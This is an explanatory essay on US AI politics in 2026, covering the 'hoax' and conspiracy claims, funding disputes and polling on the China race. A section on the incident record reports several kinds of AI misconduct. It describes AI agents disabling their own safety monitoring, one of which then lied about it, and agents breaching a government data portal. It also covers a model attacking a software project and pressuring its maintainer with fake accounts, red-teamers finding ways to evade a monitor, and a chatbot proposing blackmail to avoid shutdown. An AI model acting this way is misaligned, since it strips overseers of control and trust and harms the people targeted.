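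Thiel has since applied his story to current politics. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in summer 2026, he said that Pope Leo XIV was unintentionally serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation (Walters, 2026, *Peter Thiel in Aspen*). In Nashville, he accused the pope and Barack Obama of exploiting AI's unpopularity and presented regulation as a step towards a "one world government" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*).

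### Humans First

Opposition to AI on the American right became a force in Congress in 2025, when Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Bannon had campaigned against AI in religious terms, but Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected to the measure on other grounds. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the federal measure would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children.

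Allen had begun talking about a movement called "Humans First" that spring. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how it became an organisation. He discussed the idea with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which helped set up the organisation and lent it money. Humans First launched publicly in March 2026 with left-wing and right-wing branches. In April it became a purely conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who had helped arrange the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Allen left because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan. Some conservatives call the group a front for effective altruists, which Kremer denies.

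Kremer had earlier promoted the false theory that Barack Obama was born abroad, but her stated reasons for taking up AI involve no hidden plan. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that she was worried by stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves, and horrified by how much AI companies were spending on lobbying.

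Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, gives a different reason. He thinks transhumanism is common among the leaders of AI companies and threatens society, and that it should trouble Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. But he was never convinced that AI would destroy humanity, and he told Transformer that people now need to recognize "exaggerated narratives" about it. He is thus more doubtful about an AI catastrophe than many of the scientists who warn of one.

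People who came to the group's events mostly had practical concerns. Spitfire News spoke to some of the more than 50 people at a town hall in a New York church. An engineering student feared that AI would take entry-level jobs and hold back children's learning. A therapist had patients who took their problems to chatbots and received flattering answers. In New Jersey, Renee Spaziani helped organise a protest against a data centre with Humans First before she knew who Kremer was. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer. These interviews can't show what most supporters think, but they show that some people joined without accepting the story of a plot.

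Kremer still used some of that story's vocabulary. In an April 2026 article for The Washington Times, she wrote about jobs, electricity prices and the danger of losing control of AI, but she also attacked "globalists" and an "avalanche of globalist money". She was describing technology billionaires who say that regulation would help China while they seek permission to sell it chips. That apparent contradiction deserves an answer, but calling the billionaires "globalists" adds nothing to the argument and introduces a word with an antisemitic history, although nothing in the article refers to Jews.

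In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. The letter compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House preferred light regulation.

Kremer then led a bus tour against data centres. Its main argument, according to *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026), was that residents were subsidising rich corporations and had no say. *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) described the tour as another complication for Republicans in close midterm races.

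### Sanders and Bannon at the same event

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised it to persuade Congress to act faster on AI. The other speakers included actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

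Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke after him, wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon also said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both men object to the power of technology companies, but Sanders's treaty would require cooperation with the Chinese government, while Bannon wants to deny China American technology.

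The event followed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Bannon, Allen and Humans First had signed alongside trade unions, churches and scientists such as Yoshua Bengio. The declaration warns of a "race to replace" people in their jobs, relationships and decisions, and adds that an "influential fringe" advocates replacing humanity itself. Its wording is close to that of the conspiracy story, but it accurately attributes the wish to replace humanity only to a fringe, and describes the other kinds of replacement as the result of a race between companies.

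*Pro Human Declaration*, a petition from the campaign group Ekō in support of the declaration, uses more suggestive language. It says that billionaires like Musk and Altman are "infiltrating the highest levels of government" to keep AI unregulated. "Infiltrating" implies secrecy, but Musk took a government role publicly in 2025. The petition could have said that rich men have too much influence without implying that they were hiding it.

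Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Sanders, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper noted that such allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. They also don't need to share a theory about the motives of AI companies, because each of their main demands has a simpler justification.

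| Demand | Who makes it | Reason that needs no plot |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests and approval before release | Humans First letter | A model could help someone to make a biological weapon |
| No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe | Declaration | People may be unable to reverse a mistake |
| Safety tests for chatbots | Declaration | Chatbots can worsen a mental health crisis |
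| Legal liability for AI companies | Declaration | Companies take more care when they pay for harm |
| No campaign money from AI companies | Humans First pledge | Donations can influence the people who write the rules |
| A treaty with China | Sanders | Neither country wants to stop alone |
| No American chips for China | Bannon | China could use them for military AI |

Some of these policies may be unwise for other reasons. A slow approval system could delay useful medical tools, and Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Legislators can weigh these objections without deciding whether anyone wants to replace humanity.

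In 2021, Bannon and Torba instead urged Christians to leave mainstream economic and cultural institutions because, they said, a hostile elite controlled them. Someone who thinks AI companies are merely reckless has little reason to leave those institutions, and would need courts, regulators and elected officials to restrain the companies.

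## The story that warnings about AI are themselves a plot

On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump cast the people who want to restrain AI as conspirators. Steve Bannon, who spoke at the same event as Bernie Sanders in Washington the next day, instead attributes a secret plan to the people building it. In a string of posts on Truth Social, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He also described a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and said that only China was happy about it.

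Trump was answering the heads of AI companies, according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had published his essay calling for slower development. He cited the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight.

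Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Supporters who believe his opponents invented those scandals can conclude, without looking at any evidence about AI, that the warnings are invented too. Trump also claimed that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but didn't say where Xi had announced it.

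In other posts that day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. These claims are hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", since AI would need no guardrail if the danger were invented. Perhaps he meant that AI carries some risks, that existing powers can deal with them and that talk of extinction is exaggerated. Many people hold that view, and it doesn't depend on the warnings being a plot.

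### Support, objections and a new name for AI

Vice President JD Vance and Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump. Johnson told reporters that the industry's fears about the end of humanity were overstated and that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and they agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said, "I think this is becoming a panic", in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

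Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, objected to the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to take the lead in writing its own rules. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, promoted a bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Hawley said he was glad that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally.

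On 29 September Trump met Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The same day Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The order binds only federal agencies. On 8 October, however, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY" (Stanciuc, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, 2026), though he didn't say what would happen to such people.

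Researchers use "superintelligence", a word that Nick Bostrom popularised, for an intellect that greatly surpasses humans in almost every area. Most warnings about an AI takeover concern this kind of system. Within three weeks of calling the danger a hoax, Trump had applied the word to every AI system the government uses. This could make the warnings harder to follow, because officials now have no separate word for the systems that worry people most.

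### Do AI companies want rules that shut out rivals?

The most detailed version of the plot concerns money. In October 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, replied to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control over the officials meant to supervise it, but Sacks means that Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and makers of freely downloadable models. He was still making the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

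Rules can favor large companies because many of the costs of compliance are fixed. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might gain from the law even if the law made no one safer.

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups, which are among its most important customers. Under SB 53 the start-up in the example would pay nothing. That is good evidence against Sacks's charge in the case of this law, but not for every rule Anthropic might support.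 A requirement to withdraw dangerous models, for instance, would be hardest on companies that let people download their models, because nobody can recall all the copies.

Whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere is a separate question. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate spin to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" when they express concern about AI. Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI far more than Sacks does, also thinks that Anthropic's staff are truly worried. He still calls the company hypocritical, because its presence in the market makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build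 such systems.

Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry, and asked whether he was the hypocrite. He has since launched his own AI super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections.

In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were worried, without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives a company a strong reason to take care, because it must pay for the harm its product causes. It also gives large companies less chance to write the rules. But courts act after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more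 than it owned. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Who pays for the campaign against AI?

A second accusation concerns donors. "Astroturf", after the artificial grass, is a campaign that looks like a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens but depends on a sponsor who stays in the background. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* applies the term to Humans First, the group that Amy Kremer now leads. The article reasons roughly as follows:

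1. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who work at the Center for AI Safety, incorporated Humans First in California without advertising their jobs.
2. The Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has long supported effective altruism.
3. Humans First is therefore a front for effective altruists.
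4. When effective altruists speak of "safety", they mean control over what AI systems may say.
5. So the purpose of Humans First is censorship.

The first two claims are matters of record. Transformer also reports that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated the group in January 2026. The third claim is partly right about the group's origins, but a grant to the Center for AI Safety is not a grant to Humans First, and it doesn't show that Moskovitz or anyone else gives Kremer orders. The Dossier bases the last two claims on its view of how effective altruists have used the word "harmful". It presents no message or draft law in which Humans First asks for control over political speech.

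The Dossier also concedes that Bannon and Glenn Beck may be sincere, because they worried about technology long before anyone recruited them. "The coalition's architects didn't build these views. They harvested them," the article says. But most political campaigns begin by finding people who already agree and helping them organise. That becomes deceptive when the organisers hide who they are, in which case they should be named.

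Critics have better grounds for complaining about the group's switch from nonpartisan to conservative. The Washington Examiner reports that after the switch the group described itself as "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy". People who had come to the earlier meetings could fairly ask whether their views had shaped that description. The Daily Wire also finds it telling that the group's website used Action Network, an organising tool aimed at progressives. That choice fits what is known about the early organisers, several of whom came from the left, but it is not evidence of who controls the group.

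Humans First asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies. Spitfire News reports that Anthropic was on the list, so it seems unlikely that the group was secretly helping Anthropic.

### Paid messages on both sides

Groups that fear AI do pay people to talk about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced online creators. During the programme, they had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as extinction. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in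 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million.

Presenters don't always agree with the sponsors who pay them. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science series, whose presenter Hank Green said that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Competition for viewers may distort the message more than sponsors do. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then drew 10 million views.

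The other side has more money. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors, had raised over $140 million with its affiliates by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that its offshoot, Build American AI, was first set up to run advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. WIRED later found that a campaign linked to the group was paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. One post ended with the words "I'm Team USA!!!" The campaign chose creators with left-leaning audiences, and viewers could not see who had paid, according to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*.

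Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. The group's organisers told Axios that they had raised $80 million in total by June (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). American law lets nonprofits of this type keep their donors' names secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Leading the Future, the main industry fund, names all its donors, although Build American AI almost certainly has some that it doesn't name. Leading the Future therefore has the better record on openness about election money.

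People who fear AI also draw conclusions from incomplete evidence about money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the super PAC Leading the Future, but the company has denied funding or having any corporate affiliation with the super PAC or Build American AI, as Obsolete reports. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes Acutus, a news site that attacked "anti-AI radicalism". Model Republic found that only three of the site's 94 articles seemed to have human authors. A "reporter" who contacted a safety advocate turned out to be an AI agent. PauseAI, which campaigns against advanced AI, adds that the site's ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI". The use of an AI reporter is documented, but the link to OpenAI is an inference, as is the link The Dossier draws to Moskovitz.

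### Is fear good advertising?

A third group of critics thinks that frightening talk helps to sell AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, give a scholarly version of the argument:

1. "AI" has no agreed definition, and people use it for chatbots, surveillance cameras, killer robots and systems that nobody has built.
2. People who speak of all these as one thing, including protesters, make AI seem like a single independent agent.
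3. This helps the companies, because anyone who says that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful and therefore valuable.
4. Fear of the imaginary agent also distracts people from present harms and from the humans who cause them.

Luccioni and LaCroix compare the alarm about AI to a moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, newspapers and officials exaggerate a small incident and turn a marginal group into "folk devils". Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI comes from the heads of AI companies, and that its target is a "fictional" and "hyper-capable" version of their own software.

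Their point about definitions is useful to everyone in the dispute. Evidence that one company's coding agent attacked a computer is not evidence about a hospital's scanning software, and a reader should ask which system a warning concerns. But the comparison with moral panics assumes that fear of AI is exaggerated, which is the point in dispute. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms", so nobody can know whether fear of AI is one without first estimating how dangerous AI is. Sacks's remark about a "panic" relies on the same assumption.

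It's also unclear whether fear sells. Executives do warn of catastrophe while raising billions of dollars, and an investor may take the warning as a sign that the technology is powerful. Customers and people living near data centres may react differently. Fortune reports that another of Amodei's critics worries that gloomy talk is making business harder for AI companies and increasing resistance to data centres. Huang, whose company has profited enormously from AI, prefers reassurance. Researchers could test the marketing theory by comparing investment and sales before and after prominent warnings, and by checking whether companies that warn more raise more money than similar ones that warn less.

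| Version of the plot | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Anthropic supports some AI laws and gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for them | Anthropic spreads fear in order to shut out rivals |
| False grassroots campaign | Center for AI Safety staff set up Humans First; safety groups pay online creators | Donors direct the movement, and its real aim is censorship |
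| Marketing | Executives warn about AI while raising money to build more of it | They give the warnings because fear attracts money |

### How far a motive should lower trust

A listener who doesn't know an executive's motives can still ask how often someone in his position would give the warning if it were false. Suppose she thinks that 100 of every 1,000 new AI systems are dangerous and 900 are safe. Suppose also that an executive who gains from alarm warns about 80% of the dangerous systems and 60% of the safe ones. An outside tester who gains nothing warns about 60% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones.

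| | Executive with a motive | Tester without one |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 dangerous systems | 80 | 60 |
| Warnings about the 900 safe systems | 540 | 90 |
| All warnings | 620 | 150 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 80 ÷ 620 ≈ 13% | 60 ÷ 150 = 40% |

She should raise her belief that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 13% after a warning from the executive, and to 40% after one from the tester. The executive catches more of the dangerous systems, but his warnings are weaker evidence because he so often warns when nothing is wrong.

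His motive makes his warning weaker evidence but doesn't refute it. Her belief would fall below 10% only if he were more likely to warn about a safe system than a dangerous one, and wanting profit or regulation doesn't usually have that effect.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If 100 of 1,000 systems were dangerous, and a chip seller called 95% of the safe systems and 85% of the dangerous ones safe, he would give this assurance about 855 safe systems and 85 dangerous ones. Hearing it should lower a listener's belief that a system is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%.

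Trump's question about bankruptcy fits badly with the theory of regulatory capture. If strict rules would ruin AI companies, their leaders have good reason to keep quiet, so a warning from them is more credible than usual. Sacks assumes that strict rules would make Anthropic richer, which would make its warning less credible. A particular rule might ruin a company or enrich it, but not both.

### Checking "hoax" against the 2026 record

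A hoax is a deliberate deception, so a critic would need to show that the people giving the warning know it is false. The critic would also have to explain a growing record of incidents, some of which governments and outside evaluators have examined themselves.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so a sceptic could call them publicity. It is harder to dismiss a June incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor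 but the incident "completely unacceptable". A company that wanted the breach as publicity would hardly have left the government uninformed for months.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Even a benign cause would be worrying, because people need to see an agent's behaviour to correct it.

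The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no AI product to sell, had its own incident in July. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute reports that no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when they asked it separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

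The testers had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, so the incident doesn't show how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it's unclear how they would behave if they thought the situation was real. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment, even though it had commercial reasons to play the episode down.

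METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examined how well companies would notice this kind of thing. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which models learn from rewards, but it has since extended its monitoring to them.

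These findings show that AI systems have deceived people and attacked computers without permission, and that the people responsible for them have sometimes failed to notice, so "hoax" is the wrong word for the warnings. The findings don't prove that a takeover is coming. A takeover would require systems that could gain power and keep it while people tried to stop them. Amodei's fear that a swarm could soon control the whole internet is still a forecast.

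METR came to a similarly mixed judgement in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Trump could fairly cite METR's estimate against anyone who said that Anthropic's models were close to taking over in July, but he would also have to accept METR's reason for it, which becomes less reassuring each time a company releases a more capable model.

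## What surveys and experiments show about public understanding

Incident reports and outside tests show how AI systems behave, but not how talk of races, plots or replacement affects the people who hear it. Pollsters ask people what they think. Experimenters give different messages to randomly chosen groups, so that any later difference in opinion between the groups probably comes from the messages rather than from who was in each group. Other researchers search newspapers and social media to find out how common a way of talking is.

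Only an experiment can isolate the effect of a frame, such as a race with China, on public opinion. A poll in which most Americans want to beat China at AI doesn't show that talk of a race persuaded them, because they may already have felt that way about China. Thousands of newspaper articles about Chinese AI don't show it either, since readers can ignore or reject them. Experimenters have tested just a few of the frames that politicians and campaigners use.

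### How much Americans want to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 American adults, 43% of whom said it is extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) appears to show stronger support. RAND asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), and 72% gave at least a 6. RAND's answer to whether the public sees AI as a must-win contest was "a resounding yes".

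The two surveys agree better than their headlines do, as the full range of answers shows.

| Pew's answers | Share | RAND's ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very important | 43% | 9 or 10 | 44% |
| Somewhat important | 34% | 6 to 8 | 27% |
| Not too or not at all important | 22% | 0 to 5 | 28% |

Much of the difference between "four in ten" and "a resounding yes" comes from which answers each organisation counted. RAND counted a 6, one step above the middle of the scale, as support. If Pew had also counted "somewhat important", it could have reported 77%. The comparison is inexact, because matching a 9 to "very important" is a matter of judgement and the surveys took place a year apart.

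RAND also wrote that the public appears to think winning the race "should be a top national priority". Its questions don't support that, because RAND didn't ask people to rank American leadership in AI against other goals. Someone who gives it a 10 might also give a 10 to cheaper housing, better hospitals and avoiding a war.

Both organisations found that men and older people care more about leading. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. So did 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Neither survey tested the reason for the age gap. The language of Sputnik and missile gaps may work best on people who lived through the Cold War, but the old and the young also differ in many other ways.

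RAND found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes mainly from people's general view of China rather than their beliefs about AI. If so, a politician who mentions China in a speech about AI is drawing on an existing fear.

Pew also asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Only 12% of Americans said the United States, while 36% said China, 18% said the two were level and 33% weren't sure. Even among Republicans, whose president promises dominance, more people put China ahead than the United States. This belief may come from constant warnings about losing the race or from news of Chinese successes such as DeepSeek.

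### When pollsters make people choose

Some pollsters have asked voters directly about the usual objection to regulating AI, which is that strict rules would hand the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. Support was lower among Republicans than among Democrats and independents, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

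The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. According to Swartz, voters want both safety and an American lead, and most choose safety when they have to pick one.

These views are compatible, because a person can want both leadership and safety very much and still know which to give up first. In the usual model of framing, people give each consideration a weight. A question about leadership alone shows that people value it, but not how much weight they give it relative to safety. Many people must hold both views. If 72% of a population rate leadership at 6 or higher and just over 50% would choose safety rules over the lead, the two groups add up to just over 122%, so at least 22% must belong to both.

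Some voters probably don't believe they have to choose. They may expect safer products to sell better, or think careful testing protects the country from accidents and spies. The word "potentially" in the firm's description of the choice allows for this view. A question that described the loss as certain, or gave a date by which China would take the lead, might get a different answer.

The wording matters even more in an older poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates caution. According to TIME, the institute surveyed 1,040 Americans in June 2024, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be first. But the institute described the careful approach as one that keeps dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. A voter who cared only about national security could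 have chosen it, so although the result shows that developing AI as fast as possible is unpopular, it doesn't establish that three-quarters of voters would put safety before the national interest.

The institute's other results support this reading. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety limits and testing, while 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. Sixty-three percent wanted to ban exports of powerful models to possible adversaries such as China. Many of these voters were suspicious of both China and their own technology industry.

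The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens, had a different interest when it commissioned a March 2026 survey. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The survey compares how popular these ideas are but, unlike the Change Research question, doesn't show which of them people would give up to get another.

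| Survey | Who was behind it | Did people have to choose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Pew, a nonpartisan research centre | No | 43% call US leadership extremely or very important |
| RAND, spring 2025 | RAND, using its own income and gifts | No | 72% rate US leadership at 6 or higher out of 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026 | The polling firm | Yes, rules or the lead | A majority choose rules |
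| Human Artistry Campaign, March 2026 | Artists' groups that want copyright protection | Not in the reported comparison | Guardrails are more popular than leading China |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A group that advocates caution | Yes, careful or fast | 75% of each party choose careful |

A sponsor's interest doesn't make a poll wrong, and these sponsors want different things. Still, Pew and RAND, the organisers with the least obvious stake in regulation, ran the only two surveys that didn't ask people to choose.

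### Choices in seven countries

Political scientists have a better way to measure trade-offs, called a conjoint experiment. The experimenter combines features at random to make many versions of a policy, shows people two at a time and asks which they prefer. Because the features vary independently, the experimenter can estimate how much each one adds to a policy's chance of being chosen. People never have to say outright that they would sacrifice one aim for another.

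*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each proposal for regulating AI put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked at the national or international level. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). This effect was about four times as large as that of either other feature. The table shows how the countries differed.

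| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
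| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but so slightly that chance could explain it. Only Chinese and American respondents didn't favour international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's position in the contest. That would fit the race frame, since someone who thinks their nation is winning has less reason to accept rules that bind everyone. But the experiment didn't expose anyone to talk of a race, so it can't show whether such talk produced the difference.

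The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. Left-wing and right-wing respondents hardly differed. Well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, which may help explain why some governments' policies differ from what most citizens say they want.

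### Testing the arms race frame

The only well-known experiment on the AI race frame is now old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published it in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a larger report on American attitudes to AI. Everyone in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on systems for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. One group read nothing else. The others each read one of three short news articles:

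- **Nationalist.** The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- **Risks of the race.** An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** This article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

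Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether people agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked whether people agreed that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some US advantages.

Only the article quoting Musk had much effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%. The nationalist article had little effect, as did the appeal to common humanity, which was the closest any of these experiments came to testing loyalty to the human species as a frame.

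Even the comparison group had read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured what a patriotic argument adds once people have accepted that there is a race. It didn't measure how the idea of a race affects someone who hadn't thought of AI in that way, so the weak result for the nationalist article doesn't mean that the race frame is harmless.

It's also unclear why Musk's warning worked when Hawking's didn't, since both concerned the same catastrophic war. Musk may have been more persuasive, or Hawking's hopeful words about humanity may have distracted readers from the danger. The difference could also be luck, because three articles and two statements gave six chances for a result to stand out.

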